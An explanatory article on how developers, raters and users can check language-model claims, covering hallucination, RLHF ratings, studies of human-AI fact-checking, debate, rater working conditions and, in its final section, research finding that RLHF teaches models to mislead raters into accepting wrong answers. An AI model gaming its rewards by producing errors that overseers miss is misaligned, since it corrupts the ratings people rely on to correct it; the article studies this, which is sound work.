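# Who can check what a language model says: developers, human raters and users

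## What developers, raters and users can each see

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to what a person types. People use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which all run on these models, to look up facts about medicine, law or travel. The replies are often correct, but a wrong sentence reads much like a right one. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, points out that such errors involve no intent to deceive, so remedies for misinformation are poorly suited to them if they assume a human source with a motive.

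Several parties have a chance to catch the error. The developer is the company or group that trains the model and controls its weights, training data and usage records. It pays people, called raters, to judge the model's answers, and uses their judgments to train or test the model. Sometimes an AI rater, a second language model that often has web search, judges the answers instead. A deployer, such as a hospital or an airline, uses the developer's model in its own product or service. The user asks the question and reads or acts on the answer.

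In an invented case, a woman with weak kidneys asks the chatbot on her hospital's website about tarvexin, a fictional drug. The chatbot replies that regulators approved tarvexin in 2011, that adults should take no more than 40 milligrams a day, and that a small trial in Oulu found the drug also eases night cramps. It links to the manufacturer's leaflet after the dose. The year is right and the dose is right for most adults, but nobody ever ran the trial.

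### From training text to an answer

The developer begins with a very large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists mainly of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and moves on to another stretch.

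Producing an answer uses the same calculation. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one (often at random, weighted by probability), adds it to the text and starts again. After "regulators approved tarvexin in", the model might give 2011 a probability of 0.8 and 2012 a probability of 0.1, which is reasonable if thousands of training pages mention the year. After "a small trial in", the training text may contain nothing relevant about tarvexin, but city names follow those words in many other medical papers, so the software picks one of them. Nothing in the procedure marks which completion is based on information about the drug. The probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true, although they carry some signal about errors.

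A developer or deployer can add a search tool, which gives the model retrieved pages before it answers. Shao expects hallucinations to persist even then, as long as next-token prediction remains the core mechanism. This forecast does not cover how often they occur, which varies a great deal by subject. Shao mentions one test on scientific topics with a broad, settled consensus, in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated.

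### How ratings change the model

After this first stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. A widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust the model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly.

The model first produces two or more answers to the same question. A rater reads them, with the developer's guidelines at hand and a limit on the time for each item, and marks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which predicts human ratings. It gives each answer a score r, and a common recipe sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

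1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%, and it rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

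In this method, an answer's truth affects training only through the rater's judgment. Suppose one answer about tarvexin includes the Oulu trial and another stops after the dose. A rater with five minutes and no training in pharmacology can look up the approval year and probably find the leaflet, but will find nothing on the trial. Whether that counts against the longer answer depends on the guidelines and on the rater's patience. Either way, the reward model learns from one preference for a whole answer, not from a verdict on each claim. Developers can solve that problem by asking for a judgment on each sentence, but this doesn't give the rater any more evidence.

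If the rater accepts the Oulu trial, that is a false positive, a wrong answer that a checker accepts as right. To count false positives, a developer needs a gold label for each item, which is the verdict the developer treats as correct when scoring a rater's or a model's accuracy. Gold labels usually come from someone with more time or expertise, but they can also be wrong.

### Who holds what

When the woman reads her answer, the developer has the model's weights, the token probabilities for each word and the training text, which it can search for "tarvexin" and "Oulu". It may also have records of many other conversations, though a contract with the hospital can prevent it from seeing some of them. The developer does not know about her kidneys unless she mentioned them to the model, and it will not find out what she did after reading the answer.

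The hospital employs pharmacists, chose the instructions and documents that the chatbot works from, and can read what its own patients ask. It normally has neither the model's weights nor the training text. A hospital that runs a model with downloadable weights has the weights, but rarely the training text.

The raters did their work months earlier, on other questions, and never see this answer at all.

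The user can see the answer and the link, and she knows her own medical history. She also has the most to lose. The answer's tone is little help in checking it. Shao cites research in which people base their trust in AI on fluency and apparent authority, often overlooking accuracy, but calls the idea that hallucinations are especially persuasive speculative until tested. The user risks over-reliance, which means following an AI system's verdict when it is wrong and she would have done better without it.

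### Four questions about one sentence

Arguments about whether an AI answer is "reliable" tend to run together four questions:

1. Is the statement true?
2. Does the cited source support it?
3. Did the model have grounds for it?
4. How often is this model wrong?

Who can best judge whether a claim is true depends on the claim. Anyone can look up an approval year in a regulator's register, but a pharmacist can judge a dose better than the developer can. Forty milligrams is correct for adults in general but dangerous for this woman, because her medical record shows that she has weak kidneys, and the leaflet halves the limit for people who do. The user knows this, but the developer cannot find it anywhere in the training data and can at most train the model to ask.

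A patient can check whether the source supports the sentence by reading the leaflet, and the developer has no advantage here. But a source can support a sentence and still be wrong. Shao recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an article about microscopic bees powering computers. The article did contain the claim, but it was an April Fool's joke.

Only the developer is well placed to check whether a model had grounds for what it said. If the model makes a claim about a trial, for example, the developer can search the training text for that trial, inspect the model's probabilities and see what a search tool returned. Outsiders can do little of this because, as Shao notes, they have limited information about what data went into training or how the data shaped the model. Even the developer can't fully settle the question, since finding a page about the trial in the training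 text does not prove that the page produced the sentence. Whether the model had grounds is also a separate question from whether its claim is true, because it can guess the right year by luck or faithfully reproduce a mistake that many websites copied from one another.

A user cannot learn from experience how often the model is wrong. If a model errs in 2% of its statements about doses, someone who carefully checks 20 of them has a 67% chance of finding no errors. The developer can draw on far more conversations, but its records don't show which answers were right, so it still has to pay someone, or run an AI rater, to check a sample. Developers publish some of their results in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its tests and known risks. They can also measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the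 statements it makes with 70% confidence are true. An average over all conversations may be a poor guide to questions about kidney patients, though, and the hospital could do better on those by checking its own logs. No error rate can show whether the sentence about Oulu is wrong.

### The cost of checking

Some claims take almost no effort to check, and a proof in computer-readable form is about the easiest. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of polygons and cubes. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between two corners, for the pair of corners where that number is largest. A cube, with three dimensions and six flat sides (facets), has diameter 3. The conjecture, as Kalai (2026) states it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big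 News*, held that the diameter of a polytope with d dimensions and n facets never exceeds some fixed polynomial in d and n. In 2010, Kalai ran an online collaboration that failed to prove or disprove it.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, and the counterexamples are enormous. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts says the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure taken on trust from an AI model ("The robot tells me"). Nobody will ever list the corners of such an object, but the disproof is easy to check because it passed Lean, a system in which people and models write proofs as code. Lean's kernel, its small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can download Lean and run it. Huiberts, who studies the algorithms that the conjecture bears on, had not looked at the proof and believed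 the result because of the Lean certificate.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. He has a point, but the reader is now relying on a program that anyone can rerun rather than on OpenAI.

The kernel cannot confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English sentence. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of mathematical problems translated into Lean and found many whose meaning had changed. One problem asked for an inequality and the cases in which its two sides are equal, but the Lean version kept only the inequality. Another had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Lean's conventions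 can also mislead people, since 2 − 3 equals 0 when Lean is working with whole numbers from zero upwards. The checking software can also have bugs. One in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let at least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear finished when the kernel had not properly verified them.

Terence Tao, a mathematician who has dealt with many AI-generated proofs, warned in February 2026 that a mistranslated statement is a particular risk when AI also wrote the translation. Some of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), had a simpler problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, examined what the attached code proved. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code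 that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" would still have been misled. So for the Hirsch disproof, someone who knows both the geometry and Lean has to read the formal definitions of polytope and diameter and confirm that they are the usual ones. This takes skill, but it is far less work than following the proof.

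Suppose a model states the year a medicine was approved, gives a dose and mentions a trial in Oulu. Checking the approval year in a public register takes a minute. Checking the dose takes longer, because someone must read the leaflet and match it to a patient, but it is the most important claim to check. Searching journal databases and trial registries for the trial could take an afternoon, and finding nothing would not show that there was no trial, because small studies often go unpublished. To refute the claim outright, someone would have to ask the hospitals in Oulu.

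In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles without a search tool. Starting from the American engineer Vannevar Bush, they followed the links in each article to new subjects. Subjects more links away from Bush were generally more obscure. An AI rater, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. It labeled each claim supported, refuted, or "insufficient" if the evidence did not settle it.

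| Links from the starting article | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The supported share fell from 94% to 56%. The refuted share never rose above 2%, and it reached that level only in the ten articles nearest the start. Every row excludes subjects with no Wikipedia page, which made up nearly half of those sampled at six links.

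Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods as subjects get more obscure, and that outside evidence does not cover what it knows. The figures do not establish this, because there will seldom be a page that contradicts an invented detail about an obscure subject. Most such details will therefore be classed as "insufficient", along with true details that nobody wrote down. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper on the project's public website, they say more cautiously that the undecided claims may be real knowledge or plausible hallucination, and that the evidence cannot show which.

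The low refuted share is also less reliable than it looks. A human annotator checked 99 of the AI rater's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. On balance, then, the AI rater called too many claims false in that sample. But it marked far more claims as supported than as refuted in the full audit, with 68.4% supported and 1.2% refuted in a random sample of articles. If one in 33 of those supported claims were false, that alone would add about two percentage points to the false share, more than doubling it.

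Whether a claim is marked "insufficient" also depends on where the checker looks. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undecided. A wider set of vetted websites supported five of those six. But of 433 sampled subjects with no Wikipedia page, 122 had no usable evidence on those websites either, and the Oulu trial would probably have had none.

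## Paid raters checking sentences written by Gemini

A developer that pays people to look for something like the Oulu trial needs to know how often they reach the right verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google still called the app Bard. A typical sentence, about phosphorus and nitrogen in green lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

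Three raters from a pool trained in fact-checking had already judged each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers recruited the people being tested through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. After a short tutorial and a quiz, these participants searched the web and chose a verdict. The 475 people in the first round took about 2.4 minutes per sentence.

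A single rater matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings, and the most common verdict matched the gold label on 80.6% of sentences, or 84.7% according to an appendix to the paper. An AI rater working alone matched it 87.7% of the time.

### How the AI rater reaches a verdict

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks people had written out step by step. Given a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, the AI rater splits it into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that they supply a large share of what a person needs in a day. It searches the web, reads short extracts from the results, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence. It copies out the most useful quotations, such as that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. It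 then writes some reasoning and a verdict for each claim, and calls the sentence accurate only if every claim is.

A single run of this procedure can go wrong by chance, so the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. A checking program threw out badly formed runs, which left about 33 on average. The AI rater's verdict was the one most of these runs reached, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. If 20 of 33 runs ended in "accurate" and 13 in "inaccurate", the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. These confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

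### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

People did better than the AI rater only where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues therefore combined the two with a simple rule: accept the AI rater's verdict if its confidence is above 0.62, and otherwise use the majority verdict of the human raters. The rule sends 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people, about one in seven. On those 280, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The gain over the whole set is

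(71.3% − 60.5%) × 280 / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

or about 30 sentences, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The AI rater got roughly 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 that the rule sends to human raters. On the other 125, most of its runs agreed on the wrong answer, so no person would check them. Even flawless human raters would therefore have brought the combined system to only 93.5% accuracy. Agreement between runs is evidence that the model is consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. If the top search results all repeat an April Fool's joke, all 50 runs may quote it.

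It is also unclear whether the rule would work elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate set for tuning and chose 0.62 because it gave close to the best result on the same sentences they were reporting. This probably inflates the result only a little, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI rater alone. But a later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), from a project that Rishub Jain also led, used separate data for tuning and testing and found a much smaller gain. People and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered questions on general knowledge, long documents, expert science and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%.

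That gain of 0.4 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items, so overruling it on exactly those items would have raised the score to nearly 78%. GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were, because it was about as confident in many of its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was correct. Routing by confidence worked for the Gemini sentences because the AI rater tended to be less confident where it was more likely to be wrong. A developer would have to check that this holds for each new task and model.

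One could instead send an item to people when independent models give conflicting answers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on extracting facts from historical documents, does this and shows people both answers. Two models can still make the same mistake, but a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times would no longer determine the result by itself.

### What to show a rater

People also find the 280 sentences hard to check, so the researchers tried giving raters help. They divided raters from the same Prolific pool into ten separate groups, spreading those who had taken part in the first round evenly among them. One group worked unaided. Eight groups each saw one or more parts of the AI rater's output: its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a short debate made up of two complete write-ups, one arguing for "accurate"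 and the other for "inaccurate". Raters saw on-screen warnings that the material might mislead them.

The figures below are for individual raters on the 280 sentences. The two right-hand columns split the sentences by whether the AI rater's own verdict was right or wrong, even if the human raters didn't see it.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI rater right | AI rater wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI rater | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
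| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The paper shows the 45% only in a chart; it follows here from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI rater's full case did very well when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than chance and much worse than people with no help, which shows clear over-reliance. Across the 280 sentences, the full case added about 25 correct verdicts where the AI rater was right and lost about 18 where it was wrong, so most of the benefit cancelled out. Quoted evidence added only about 14 where the AI rater was right, but lost none where it was wrong.

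This is probably because the AI rater can search well and still draw the wrong conclusion. A good quotation is useful to a person who thinks about it, even if the AI rater has misread it. But when the quotation comes with a verdict and a fluent argument, many people rely on the argument instead of judging the quotation themselves. The routing rule makes this worse because it sends people the sentences on which the AI rater's conclusions are least reliable. A persuasive argument would do little harm on sentences where the AI rater's confidence is high, but the developer can use its verdict on those without asking a human.

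Showing raters the AI rater's verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also made them worse where the AI rater was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect there. The harm therefore seems to come from presenting support for the verdict, but the evidence for this is weak because the result for the verdict alone only just missed the usual threshold for significance.

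In a side experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but those who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters took longer with every form of assistance than without it, and longest with the search results alone, probably because they had the most to read.

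The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% with quoted evidence has a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time if the evidence had no effect. But the researchers compared nine assisted groups with the same unaided one. If the nine comparisons were independent and no form of help worked, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this good. The case for quoted evidence therefore depends partly on whether other experiments find a similar improvement.

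*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison run at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The 162 participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the details wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

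People given explanations worked faster but accepted too many details. They took 25 seconds per correct judgment, compared with 33 for people given paragraphs and 46 for people given the article, and they accepted 86.5% of the details when only 70% were right. Based on the published averages, they caught only about 40% of the wrong details, compared with about 74% for people given the article and 81% for people given paragraphs. They also accepted more of the right details, so overall accuracy barely differed between the groups and didn't show how many more errors they missed.

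The experiment was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the model had to justify every answer, even the false ones, while participants read that a different AI would "check the answer". A model free to disagree would have misled them less often. Still, the comparison supports the main idea in the DeepMind result, that people detect more errors with source material than with an argument about it.

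A Danish experiment appears to contradict this. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. According to a summary in a later thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adding an explanation did not increase over-reliance. But even participants who got no explanation saw the AI's verdict and its certainty. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict, whereas Jain and colleagues compared their raters with people who had seen nothing from the AI. The evidence was also very easy to reach, with two passages one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim.

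### Critique and debate

Researchers have long hoped that a second AI could point out the first one's mistakes. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looked for bugs in code, did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In early experiments, debate helped mostly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

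In the DeepMind experiment, debate protected raters from over-reliance but did not help them, and their overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of any group. The researchers suspect that people ignored much of the debate. Raters had to read twice as much text as with any other form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. A rater who reads two polished cases for opposite verdicts also learns very little about which to believe, unless one contains a mistake the rater can spot.

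Experiments designed around debate have produced better results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 became 6.9 points more accurate after a debate, but slightly less accurate after advice from a single AI arguing one side. The gain was largest, at 15.2%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs, so debate was less helpful to the people who most needed correcting.

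In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose obscure scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and made sure that about half of their human judges started with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single AI adviser. The improvement after debate is real, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than chance. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50% on average, and the percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it.

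Taking a majority vote of the judges' verdicts also helped in Carro and colleagues' study, raising accuracy after debate to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise it further. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

### Practice

The best result in the DeepMind paper is 91.3%, for a system that sent the 280 doubtful sentences to human raters with search results and quoted evidence. The same system scored 2 points lower with unaided raters, but the evidence may not account for the whole difference.

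But to get enough verdicts for a majority vote, the researchers had reopened the study to everyone who had taken part before. The unaided raters in the 89.3% system came from the first round, while many of those who saw the evidence had already spent hours checking Gemini's sentences. The researchers mention this experience as a possible reason for the high score.

In a final round, raters from the same pool, by now more practised, again checked all 1,918 sentences. Individual raters without help scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, about the same as raters shown quoted evidence had scored earlier. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters shown evidence, a difference too small to mean anything. Showing raters everything the AI rater had produced, including its confidence, now lowered their score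 on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%.

It makes sense that evidence helps beginners most. They may not know what to search for or when to stop, and the AI rater's quotations help with both. Someone who has checked 100 sentences has learned how to search, and gains little from a list of pages they would have found anyway. Some of the improvement may also come from raters dropping out, since people who are bad at a task or dislike it tend not to return. In either case, a company can't assume that help tested on beginners will work for experienced raters.

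Xu and colleagues also tested beginners but gave them a different kind of help. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The beginners' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Nearly all of the clear improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the term doesn't quite fit, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had unaided, although they didn't catch many more of them.

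### What counts as correct

These accuracies measure agreement with gold labels, which people also made. If each of the three trained raters were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be wrong on 2.8% of sentences, more than the 1.6 points gained by routing. The true error rate may be lower, because Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate.

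The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Raters who type the same words into the same search engine will read the same pages and may make the same mistake. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labelled data, warns that if people or models share a bias, their agreement can look like strong evidence for a wrong label. Such errors would also distort the comparison between people and AI, because a human rater who repeats the trained raters' mistake gets credit for it.

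Strict rules about sources don't entirely prevent this. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, an early student project at the University of Chicago, Dunn tried to get false claims past increasingly strict checking procedures. The strictest required several reputable sources and another that the rater had found independently. A claim that scientists had conclusively shown that precognition, the paranormal ability to foresee events, exists still passed. An encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics all seemed to support it.

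Experts often disagree even when they check carefully. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, had specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from AI answers about politics and current events. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

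An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts scored 0.39 on the final test set. Suppose two experts each call 80% of claims true and 20% false. If they assigned those labels at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of claims. With an alpha of 0.39, they would disagree 61% as often, or on about one claim in five.

That is a lot of disagreement about whether something is true. The same project got a higher alpha, 0.72, for whether an answer was politically neutral, which most people would expect to be more contentious. Wilde and colleagues examined the experts' reasons and found that the experts mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to read the claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. An expert can know exactly which governments have said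 so and still be unsure whether they add up to "most". A more senior expert settled such cases, which produces a usable gold label but leaves the claim ambiguous.

The senior fact-checkers also reviewed more than 200 claims that NewsBench's AI rater had rated false and the experts had rated true. In 60% of these, they found either that the AI rater was right or that the claim had a real problem. One claim, for example, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. This is good evidence that the experts had missed problems. But we can't use it to estimate how often they were wrong overall, because the 60% includes arguable cases and the review left out claims that the AI rater had rated true and the experts had rated false.

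The two projects also treat missing evidence in opposite ways. Jain and colleagues let their Prolific raters answer "unsupported" or "disputed" but scored both as "inaccurate". NewsBench told its experts to mark a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicts it, and to mark everything else "true". A careful Prolific rater who found nothing about the invented trial in Oulu would probably choose "unsupported", and the sentence would be scored as inaccurate, whereas a NewsBench expert who found nothing would have to mark it "true". Both would be following their rules, so an accuracy figure from either project is hard to interpret without knowing which rule applied.

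The DeepMind scoring also counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, whatever the gold label was. This is defensible in a study of accuracy, but a developer might well prefer a rater who admits uncertainty to one who guesses. The single accuracy figure also combines false sentences that raters accepted with true sentences that they rejected, although the first error is usually far more dangerous when the sentence is about a drug dose.

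Jain and colleagues tested single sentences because good gold labels were easier to collect for them. But users read whole answers, where small error rates add up. In NewsBench's May 2026 test, the AI rater judged 4.3% of the claims in Claude Opus 4.7's answers to be false. Those answers contained 17 claims on average, and 41.1% of the answers had at least one claim it judged false. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.85% and 8.9%. The AI rater runs partly on GPT-5.5, so the shared bias that *JABER* describes could account for some of GPT-5.5's lead. Checking claims separately also misses what an answer leaves out, such as a warning that the tarvexin limit is lower for people with weak kidneys.

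### Rating as a job

People who rate Gemini's answers for a living work under different conditions from Prolific volunteers in an experiment. Many work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Business Standard reports that in 2023 Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, and that GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000. A GlobalLogic employee said that nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project were on contracts without benefits or paid leave.

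Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces part of a Guardian investigation in which workers said starting pay was $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for super raters. The newspaper spoke to ten of Google's raters, who complained of tight deadlines and of working in isolation. Nobody outside Google knows how many such workers there are, but The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate of up to 12,000 across seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article.

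Deadlines matter because checking is slow. Jain and colleagues told their raters to value quality over quantity, and they took 2.4 minutes per sentence in the first round and about four minutes per sentence on the harder ones. If a claim takes as long to check as a sentence did in the first round, an answer with 17 claims would take about 40 minutes. A rater with much less time has to choose which claims to check, or judge the answer by how it sounds.

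Raters are also limited by their expertise. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch saw internal guidelines for GlobalLogic's raters that changed how they handle specialist subjects. Raters without critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics, had been asked to "please skip this task," according to the old version quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Under the new version, they were not to skip prompts that need specialist knowledge. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

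Under the new rule, raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a task if it was missing much of the information or involved harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that the change could lower accuracy, since the point of skipping had been to pass the question to someone who knew more.

The harm this rule does depends on what Google does with the notes. If Google sets aside a non-specialist's view of a cardiology answer, or uses it only to judge whether the answer is clear, the rule does little harm. If the rating counts the same as a cardiologist's, a confident and well-written error has a good chance of getting through. Google replied, according to Engadget, that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. They could still have an indirect effect, for instance if Google uses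 them to test versions of a model and decide which to release.

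## The dispute over whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot

Raters approve of some wrong answers, so RLHF might make a model better at producing errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with paid raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) and found a large effect. Their paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2026 the conference's blog track published a reanalysis by three researchers who had tried to build on the work and came to think that bugs explained much of the result.

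The hypothesis involves three scores, which Wen and colleagues call rewards. The first is true correctness, which experts with plenty of time can usually establish. The second is the human rating, which one person gives after a quick check. Training directly uses only the third, a proxy that is usually a reward model's score, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

Training raises the proxy score, and whether correctness also rises depends on how closely the two agree. Suppose raters tend to believe answers that contain a precise statistic and rarely check where the number came from. The reward model learns the same preference, and training then makes invented statistics more common, which raises the proxy score without improving correctness. Human ratings of the finished model may also rise, because the people who judge it share the weakness of the people whose ratings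 trained it. The developer would then think the model had improved.

This last step was the one that needed testing, because a model can also raise its proxy score without fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues give the example of an older summarising model that was trained on an automatic score called ROUGE and produced summaries people could barely read.

### Stories and programs

In the main task, a model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The answers treated as correct came from groups of three to five people who had read the stories without a time limit. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set averaging 34.

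Wen and colleagues compared two versions of each model, one from before RLHF and one from after. The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion weights each. For the stories, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such stories. The other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two models and pick the better one. For the programs, they used tests instead of a reward model. A program received the full reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

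The researchers then hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the story answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. They drew 250 questions for each task. Story raters could consult the story but had three minutes. The average story is about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so raters could only search for the relevant passage. Program raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

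| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The left-hand figures are false positive rates, calculated only on questions that both versions got wrong. After training, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely rose, if at all. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

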